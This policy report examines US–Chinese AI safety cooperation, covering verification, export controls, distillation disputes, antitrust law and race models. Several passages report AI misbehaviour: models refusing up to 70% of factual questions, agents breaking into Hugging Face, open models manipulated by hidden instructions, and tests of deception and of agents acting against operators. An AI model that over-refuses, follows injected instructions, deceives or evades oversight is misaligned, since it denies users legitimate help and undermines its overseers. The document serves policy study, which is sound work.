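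The overlap is even greater for agents, since businesses are unlikely to buy ones that ignore instructions. A company that gave a rival a method for making agents follow instructions could soon lose customers to that rival.

The risk of helping a rival compete depends on what it already knows. RLHF has been public for years, so two companies could discuss its failures without either gaining much advantage. Sharing a new method is riskier, and would probably give the most help to the company that is further behind.

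Some training methods limit what a model can do without making it noticeably better at anything. Chinese researchers have published several, according to AI Safety in China. A team at South China University of Technology trained open-weight models to give harmless, irrelevant answers to dangerous questions. If someone later retrains the model for harmful purposes, it loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities tried to erase hazardous knowledge from a model so that retraining could not bring it back. US companies that release open weights could use either method, but would gain little commercial advantage from it. Publishing a defence lets attackers study it, so the methods have to work even against attackers who understand them.

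### Checking a claim without seeing everything

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier would check only the developer's statement that it used a particular dataset. Because the verifier learns less, verification suits rival companies better than evaluation does.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carried only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew beforehand how much the other could see. In the same way, a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model would not show a competitor how to train a better one.

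Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security systems, and one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find bugs. The larger problem is that few of these tools are ready. Methods for checking computing power are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs of how software behaves do not yet work for large language models. Joint research might be easier at this stage, since neither side has much of a lead to protect, but that research won't help companies check each other's claims next year.

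*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, proposes that the US and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. The three questions have very different answers for these two kinds of information. Large data centres are hard to hide, and knowing where they are doesn't show a rival how to train a model, although it would interest a military planner. Updates on unreleased models would be commercially valuable and very hard to check.

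An independent evaluator could check such updates without revealing everything to a rival. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the access excludes model architecture, user data and legal information. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask it to redact only the kinds of information the two have defined in advance. A Chinese company could read the published analysis, but it would have to trust a US nonprofit. Chinese laboratories would need an equally independent evaluator, and CAICT, which belongs to a ministry, would probably not persuade many Americans.

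### What nuclear rivals shared

The US has helped a far more dangerous rival with safety. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could launch a weapon alone. The locks did not make the weapons more powerful, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The US also had little need to check whether the Soviets used the designs, because it lost almost nothing if they didn't.

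AI companies have few safety measures that they can separate neatly from the product. A filter that screens requests before they reach a model is fairly separate. But RLHF changes the model itself, so a company that explained how it trained an agent to obey would be explaining part of how it built the agent.

The two countries also worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. Bucknall and colleagues credit the countries' Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control talks. Governments ran that programme and wanted a treaty. AI companies have no treaty to verify, so a government would probably have to create the demand for work on verification.

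Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the US and China began to cooperate after their political opening in the early 1970s, including on nuclear power and the safety and security of civilian nuclear work. The US was far ahead in all these areas, and China was eager to learn. With such a large lead, the US could share knowledge at little competitive risk. US AI companies have less room to share, because Zhipu is already close to them in hacking ability.

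Even well-established cooperation can lapse. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries have kept meeting unofficially, with several rounds of talks since 2018, including one at the centre in July 2026.

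### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The best precedent among AI companies comes from two US rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, which ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) published its own report the same day.

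Each company tested the other's models through the API, the ordinary interface that developers' programs use to send questions to a model. Both switched off some of the filters around their own models so that the tests could run. Anthropic used an agent based on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models. It judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were very good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. On questions designed to provoke false statements, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and gave more wrong answers.

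This exchange does well on the three questions. Neither company learned how the other trained its models. The weaknesses were in products that anyone could already examine. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each could try to reproduce the other's findings on its own models.

The exchange was limited for the same reasons. Bowman and colleagues could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, where a plan to deceive might appear. They left out OpenAI's strongest reasoning model because their software did not work with it. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the reports were published.

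According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after their joint safety tests, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, still hoped that such tests would become regular.

The companies came close to another round in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that they had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have used the other's commercial models through the API and promised not to keep any data. According to UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, The Information's account rests on one unnamed source, and both companies declined to comment. It is unclear whether they concluded the deal.

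The agreement's promise about data addresses the 2025 dispute, but the agreement covers only commercial models, which leaves a large gap. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that serious safety work between companies may require access to unreleased models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, so the agreement would not have covered them. SBS also reports that Elon Musk has since proposed that rival laboratories review each other's models before release.

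A US–Chinese version would be even harder. A tester sends a model many questions and collects the answers, which is also how a company distils a model. US companies already accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, and they would have little reason to trust a promise to delete the answers because they couldn't check that it was kept. Instead, each company could run the other's tests on its own machines while an independent evaluator watches.

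### Open weights as sharing without talks

Chinese developers already share a great deal with US companies by publishing model weights. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in. The more restricted US models were probably less useful because an investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands, and a cautious model may treat them as a request to attack someone. Zhipu didn't have to approve the work or know about it.

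Open weights make a developer's claims easier to check than anything in the table does, because anyone with enough computers can test them. They do much worse at limiting what competitors and attackers gain. A competitor can build on the finished model, even if it learns less about the data and methods behind it. An attacker can study the model in private for as long as it takes and pass on an altered copy with little oversight. UA.News reports that open models were generally easier than closed ones to manipulate with hidden instructions in Gray Swan's tests, although the most vulnerable came from Nvidia, a US company.

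Some people in the Chinese industry accept that openness should have limits. In a 2025 *Science* article, summarised by AI Safety in China, legal scholars and experts from Alibaba and DeepSeek praised Chinese regulation for placing few restrictions on open-source releases, but said that misuse could bring "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is an example of such caution.

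US developers with closed models can share their tests more safely than their weights. Anthropic has begun releasing evaluation materials for other developers, including a benchmark called SHADE-Arena and tests of whether agents act against their operators. A Chinese laboratory can run these on its own models without signing an agreement or telling Anthropic the results.

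## Which laws, sanctions and disputes keep the companies apart?

No known US or Chinese law forbids AI companies to discuss safety with foreign rivals. But both governments control things that a serious exchange would need, such as technical details, data and access to models, and a company that misjudges the rules can face heavy penalties. Most of the barriers make an exchange slow or risky without banning it, and companies that want to exchange unpublished safety work have to involve their lawyers.

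### Chip controls and the Entity List

Since October 2022, US companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, the Trump administration set new terms in a rule on Nvidia's H200 chip, and Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) is promoting a bill to write those terms into law. Two laboratories can compare test results without sending each other chips, so these controls barely affect a small exchange. They would matter if a US company wanted to lend a Chinese partner computing power for a large joint experiment.

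The Entity List is a bigger obstacle. Anyone sending goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to a foreign organisation on the list needs a licence. The Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, and BAAI in March 2025. It linked both organisations' AI work to China's military, and both objected. The two were among the Chinese organisations with the strongest ties to foreign safety work. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first signatories in Seoul, and BAAI had spent years bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together.

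Americans may still talk to people at Zhipu and read their papers. US export rules do not apply to information that is already public, or to basic research that scientists intend to publish, so a published safety paper needs no licence. Other unpublished technology may need a licence if it goes to Zhipu, even if a US company could send it to most Chinese firms without one, and officials presume that they should refuse the licence. It is unclear whether a set of test questions counts as technology under these rules. The rules mostly restrict what goes to Zhipu, so Zhipu could send its results to a US laboratory without a US licence.

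The penalties could become stricter. An article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, proposes punishing Chinese companies for distillation with Entity List designations and a new sanctions order under the president's emergency economic powers. Depending on its wording, such an order could bar Americans from almost all dealings with a company, which might outlaw conversations that are legal today.

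### Company bans on Chinese customers

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other places it does not serve. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary cannot buy access to Claude. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking more traffic from there.

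These are company policies, so Anthropic or OpenAI could make an exception for a joint safety test without an act of Congress. An executive would need some courage to approve one, though, because both companies have publicly accused Chinese rivals of abusing access to their models.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The restrictions were later lifted, but a company planning a project with a Chinese partner would have to allow for another such request while the project was under way.

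### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Whether a safety exchange violates it depends mainly on what the companies agree to do. Customers lose nothing if two developers tell each other how an attacker broke into their systems. But if the developers agree to delay their next models by six months, customers have to wait for a product they would have had sooner under competition, and a court might well object even if the reason was safety.

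Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of AI development. Current and former officials are sceptical that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern.

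However, a friendly official cannot stop a private lawsuit. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow the technology down. Even a weak case can take years to defend and force companies to hand over internal emails, so their lawyers have reason to be cautious.

On 23 July 2026 senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to reduce this risk, alongside two members of the House. Under the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could exchange information or help about serious AI security risks, and could agree to delay or limit a model. The conditions are fairly strict:

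- Reducing the risk must be the companies' exclusive purpose, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other.
- Before they delay or limit a model together, they must notify the head of the antitrust division in writing.
- A company that receives information must have internal controls that limit its use for anything else.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.

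The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a project by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall. This is a sensible safeguard, since a badly designed exchange of information on weapons could increase those risks.

The first risk on the bill's list is the potential for AI to be "stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed, or deployed" by a "covered nation", or by an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs, in a way that seriously threatens national security. US defence law includes China among the covered nations. Read literally, the entry covers more than theft, so US companies could also coordinate against a model that a Chinese state laboratory had trained by itself, if the model posed a serious enough threat.

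Later entries cover AI that resists human oversight, helps people build weapons or improves itself. Chinese developers would be useful partners on these risks, and the bill's wording does not clearly exclude them. The bill takes its definition of who may take part from a 2015 cybersecurity law, which includes private entities but excludes foreign powers, so a privately owned Chinese company might qualify but a state laboratory probably would not. Even with an antitrust exemption, companies would still have to follow export law, so OpenAI would need to check the Entity List before sending anything to Zhipu.

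The bill's sponsors are clearly not thinking of cooperation with China. In a statement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), Banks says American companies "must be able to collaboratively defend against our adversaries". Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill. Schnabel, who heads one of those groups, and Crane argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

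Congress had not decided by mid-November whether to give AI developers an antitrust exemption. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked contributors whether developers who coordinate a slower rollout need special protection or can rely on existing law.

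### Chinese rules on data, secrets and travel

A Chinese company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. The Straits Times reports that the internet regulator defines this broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Detailed results on how a model helps with hacking might qualify. Since 2024, however, a company has generally had to treat its data as important only once regulators have told it to or have published a description that covers the data. Until then, companies can exchange results more easily, despite the broad definition.

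State-secrets law creates a vaguer risk. Since May 2024, a revised version has also required organisations to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A private developer that tests its own chatbot may hold few of these. Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT are closer to the government, and their researchers might struggle to tell which test results an official would later call sensitive.

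Chinese rules from 2021 prohibit anyone from giving details of an undisclosed software vulnerability to a foreign organisation or individual, except the maker of the affected product. If Zhipu's model found a new flaw in Microsoft software during a hacking test, the kind of finding that makes these tests worrying, Zhipu could warn Microsoft but could not describe the flaw to OpenAI.

Beijing has published no order against visiting the US, but the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid going there. Officials reportedly feared that they might disclose confidential work, or that the US might detain an executive to gain leverage. People who went anyway were supposed to report their plans beforehand. Concordia AI's staff visited OpenAI in October 2026, so the advice does not prevent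 all visits. Engineers from the two countries can also meet in Singapore or Geneva, or on a video call.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue they use to control technology exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts 23 AI technologies among them. The ministries want to prohibit exports of six of these and restrict the other 17, which companies could export only with a licence.

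For the core technology of large models, which includes unpublished weights, source code and architecture, the draft requires a licence if the model meets any one of these thresholds:

- It has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights). ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models above this since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 and none from Zhipu or DeepSeek.
- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
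- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The ranking test is the least predictable, because different organisations produce different rankings and the draft names none of them. The test includes safety rankings, so a company whose model came ninth in a respected one could need a licence to share the model's core technology, even if the model was otherwise unremarkable.

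Legal summaries of the draft mention no entry for safety tests or evaluation data as such, so ordinary test scores and question lists seem to fall outside it. A hacking test could still be covered because of the tools it uses. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that generates malicious code and evades defences among the prohibited technologies, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A laboratory that built such an agent to test what its model could do might be unable to send it to a US colleague for checking. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence above certain thresholds, even though defenders use it too.

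The draft does directly restrict one kind of safety tool, systems that detect AI-generated content. Exporting those with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch) would require a licence. Exporting similar systems that China uses to manage risks from data crossing its borders would be prohibited at 95% or above.

There are also large exceptions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that the draft does not cover AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), says that cross-border joint research and work on international standards would get automatic licences, with "immediate approval upon filing". If officials apply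 this generously, the companies would need to do little more than file a form to start a joint safety project.

Colville is less sure how quick automatic licensing would be. China has no established procedure for it in technology exports, and automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He also points out that officials could later use the system to delay or block particular releases. The relief seems to apply only to restricted technologies, so it would not help with a prohibited hacking agent.

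Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the draft was still a proposal on 3 December. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of any of the 40 technologies abroad or license them for use there. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence, because its purpose is to let officials see what companies export. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, ChinaTalk reports, so a laboratory that informally lends unpublished weights to a foreign tester should probably not assume it is exempt.

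### The distillation dispute

The accusations of copying became much more detailed in 2026. In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract US capabilities, according to testimony by Mahmood (2026). The same month, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports. Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

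The US government then took up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, which he said could remove a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

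On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports that it sets out which US systems each company distilled and why, for example to improve at mathematics or code review. The agencies also described methods:

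- The companies sent requests through many different routes to get around access bans.
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- They used large numbers of fraudulent accounts and tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning.

The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Their account is far more specific than earlier accusations, and it is hard to see why a company would need a network of fake accounts for innocent research. The US companies hold much of the underlying evidence, such as account records and internet addresses, but they compete with the six firms and would benefit if Washington punished those firms. Outsiders cannot easily check how much copying contributed to any Chinese model.

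China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claims and said that the US wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It called distillation "a common practice" worldwide, including among US companies, and accused Washington of double standards and of using distillation as a pretext to suppress foreign competitors. It threatened "resolute countermeasures". Distillation is common, as the ministry said, but companies normally distil their own models or have permission, and the ministry's argument does not address the charge about fraudulent accounts. The six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

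### Why a safety test looks like copying

The dispute makes joint testing less likely because testing a model and copying it both involve querying it heavily and keeping the answers. Testers looking for deception also want to read the model's hidden reasoning, which the agencies accuse Chinese companies of trying to extract.

The number of queries does not reliably distinguish honest testing from copying. Anthropic's figures come to an average of about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it held thousands of simulated conversations, so an honest tester using one account could easily have more exchanges per account than a copier who spreads the work over many. The Schiff–Banks bill's definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities", but a company that can see the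 queries in its records still has to guess their purpose.

Defences against copying can also spoil a test. RTTNews' *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agencies advised US companies to check customers' identities more strictly and to move suspected attackers to less capable models, while admitting that this could affect legitimate users. They also suggested altering the answers that suspects receive. If a Chinese tester puts 5,000 questions to a US model, and the company's software quietly switches the account to a weaker one after 2,000, the tester will publish a score that describes neither model and may conclude that the stronger one is safer than it is.

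The agencies also urged US developers to share with one another what they learn about distillation campaigns. A Chinese team that triggered an alarm at one company might lose access at several. The team could avoid this by declaring the project beforehand, using a named account and agreeing to a limit on the number of questions. But the US company would have to trust a partner that its own government may have accused by name.

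### Two researchers compare a hacking test

A researcher at Zhipu in Beijing and a researcher at a US laboratory might want to know whether their models could help an amateur break into a company's network. Each would run the same test on an unreleased model, and the two would then compare results. This is close to the hardest case, because Zhipu is on the Entity List and among the six accused companies, and because hacking is a sensitive subject in both countries.

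| What they want to do | Permission they need | Legal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Use a test that anyone can download | None beyond their employers' | Low |
| Send an unpublished US test to Zhipu | A US licence, if the test counts as controlled technology | High: no clear line between questions and technology |
| Send the US model's scores to Zhipu | The US company's approval, after an export check | Moderate: a score is probably free to send, but advice on how to raise it may not be |
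| Send Zhipu's scores to the US | Zhipu's approval; a security assessment if the results are important data | Moderate: regulators could change what they count as important |
| Send the US a new software flaw that Zhipu's model found | None is available, unless the US laboratory makes the software | Low: the 2021 rules forbid it |
| Send the US Zhipu's hacking agent | Registration now, if it fits an entry in the draft; a licence or a ban later | High: the draft may change |
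| Let Zhipu query the US model | An exception to the US company's ban, and an export check | High for an unreleased model |
| Meet in California | A US visa and Zhipu's consent; perhaps a report to Chinese officials | Unclear: nobody has published the travel advice |
| Agree to delay both models if they score too high | Antitrust advice, and perhaps a Justice Department review | High: the exemption has not become law |

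The two researchers could do a limited comparison fairly soon by choosing a public test, running it separately and exchanging one number each. If Zhipu's model completed 40 of 100 attacks and the US model 55, both would learn that they had a similar problem.

They would then want to know which attacks worked and why, which is where most of the difficulties start. The records of a successful attack may contain malicious code, undisclosed flaws and the prompts that made the model perform best. A lawyer on the US side would have to remove anything that looked like controlled technology. Someone on the Chinese side would have to take out the new vulnerabilities and check whether the rest counted as important data. The researchers might end up with a short list of attack types and the success rate for each. Publishing that list would make it easier to share, since published information is outside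 both countries' export controls, but each company would have to accept that its customers, its other competitors and hackers could read it.

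## Does great-power rivalry rule out cooperation on safety?

Most of the rules that would trouble those two researchers exist because their governments see AI as a contest. But the US and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety despite their rivalry. Whether the US and China can do the same with AI depends largely on how much a country gains by pressing ahead while the other holds back, and on whether each can see what the other is doing.

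### A two-player example

Suppose two countries must each choose between racing to develop AI and restraining development until safety research catches up. The table gives one country's score for each outcome, using invented numbers.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 4 | 1 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is best for both countries and gives each a payoff of 4. A country that restrains alone falls behind and gets 1. A country that races gets 3 if the other restrains and 2 if the other also races. If *p* is the chance that the other country restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least one half, so the main problem is getting each country to trust that the other will restrain.

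If the prize for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, always one point more than restraint. Both countries therefore race however much they trust each other, and each gets 2 when it could have had 4.

Inspections can give each country better grounds for estimating *p*, and they can also change the scores. A country that catches a cheat early can start racing again, so it loses less by having restrained alone. If this raises its score from 1 to 1.5 while the cheat's prize stays at 3, restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. Early detection should also shrink the cheat's prize.

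Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model of two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leading state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how costly a loss of control would be, and how sure the states are that anyone can build such a system. Different values produce four "worlds":

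- In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe looks so costly that both states pause.
- In Trust, both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race. The example with a prize of 3 is of this kind.
- In Preemption, both race, especially when they are nearly level. The example with a prize of 5 belongs here.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A joint pause becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited, but they think it is growing as people take the risks more seriously. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe.

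*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a gloomier model, in which fear of disaster does not restrain anyone. It compares AI with a nuclear standoff, where the smallest prize that justifies a first strike is

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage if it does not, and *I* is a cost the attacker pays either way. With π at one half and *I* at 1, doubling *D* from 10 to 20 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 12 to 22, so a country has less reason to start a more destructive war. In the AI model, *D* does not affect the decision, because a country that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival causes one, and waiting does not make a disaster less likely.

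The two models therefore differ on whether one country's restraint makes everyone safer. US restraint probably does to some extent, because Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from US AI models and would also slow down if there were fewer new ones to learn from.

The size of the prize depends partly on what leaders believe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China led. Anyone who believes this is in the second version of the example. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how US companies promoted such beliefs, often while seeking military contracts or lighter regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting US work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Some of the people who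 make these claims are sincere and may be right about the prize, but many of them also profit when the US government believes them.

### How far ahead is the US?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best US ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average gap of about seven months from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

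Two other measurements from 2026 are narrower. In May, Epoch AI put open models about four months behind closed ones. US companies such as Nvidia also publish open models, so this only approximates the gap between the two countries. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks. That result is weak evidence about biology, or about whether an agent stops when told to.

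Epoch dates models by their public release, but US companies often hold back their strongest models for months. ChinaTalk adds two months for this and puts the real US lead at about nine months. The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover about half of it by distilling US models. Chinese companies also save money by waiting, since training data that is new and expensive in the US often sells for far less a few months later.

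These figures indicate how soon China will have a comparable model, but not what a government could do with a better one in the meantime, so they don't show whether the US has room to slow down. People draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same number. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the US was "only six to nine months ahead" and concluded that every month counts, while the ChinaTalk author thinks a similar lead leaves room to slow down.

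### Pressure before a deal

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not bargain in good faith on AI safety until it is much further behind the United States. McGuire led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He wrote the article before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

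McGuire accepts that the two countries have a common interest in keeping terrorists from building a biological weapon with AI. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind, and see safety talks mainly as a way to get US technology. His main evidence is the 2024 talks in Geneva. He wants the US to close the loopholes in its chip controls to extend its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. He thinks this is feasible because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as US firms.

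His best argument is that a government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits, while one that is two years behind and frightened of what US models can do would gain from a deal that limits both sides. In the two-player example, a larger US lead reduces what China gains by racing alone, because China would probably lose anyway.

But McGuire's argument depends on how China would react, and he mostly assumes the answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what China would do if the US obtained an overwhelming advantage. It might negotiate, but it might also put all its effort into making its own chips. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make US models four times as capable as China's, and a two-year lead would make them 64 times as capable. To negotiate a deal, Chinese officials would have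 to trust a rival that far ahead to honor it.

His claims about verification are also in tension. He says any agreement today would be impossible to verify, but expects China to comply with a later one for fear that superior US models would detect cheating. Better AI may well help with detection, but nobody has shown that it can reveal what happens inside a closed data centre.

McGuire replies that it would be worse for the US to loosen its export controls and hope that China behaves, or to wait for a disaster frightening enough to change minds. He would accept a dialogue now if it covered only safety and not export controls. Since he wrote, China has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with most controls still in place. This shows that Beijing will talk under pressure, but not whether it will accept limits, because nobody has published any.

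### Slowing down by as much as the lead

Amodei shares McGuire's view of export controls but also wants US companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that recursive self-improvement may let AI progress outrun people's ability to control it. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which made him fear that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

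He proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with China as far as possible. He writes that even an extra year or two for safety research could allow developers to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei argues that if US companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance centre GovAI, quotes him: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he hopes to widen the lead over three to five years, so that both sides have more room to negotiate later.

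The US can act on Amodei's rule without waiting for Beijing. In a follow-up essay of 30 November, he proposed a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects the longer period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though he is very unsure of the figure. Two months is much shorter than a lead of seven to nine months, so the rule would hardly constrain the first steps.

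Rivalry would limit how long the US could slow AI development for safety. With a nine-month lead, the US could not delay for one or two years without falling behind, unless its lead grew or China slowed down too. Lifland goes further. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

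The evidence on how much China depends on the US helps Amodei's case. If Chinese companies make much of their progress by following US companies, they will also slow down when US companies do. A ChinaTalk article considers two cases. Limiting US companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power. If US companies instead held back finished models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Delaying release does less for safety, though, when the danger comes from a model still inside the laboratory, as it did in the Hugging Face case.

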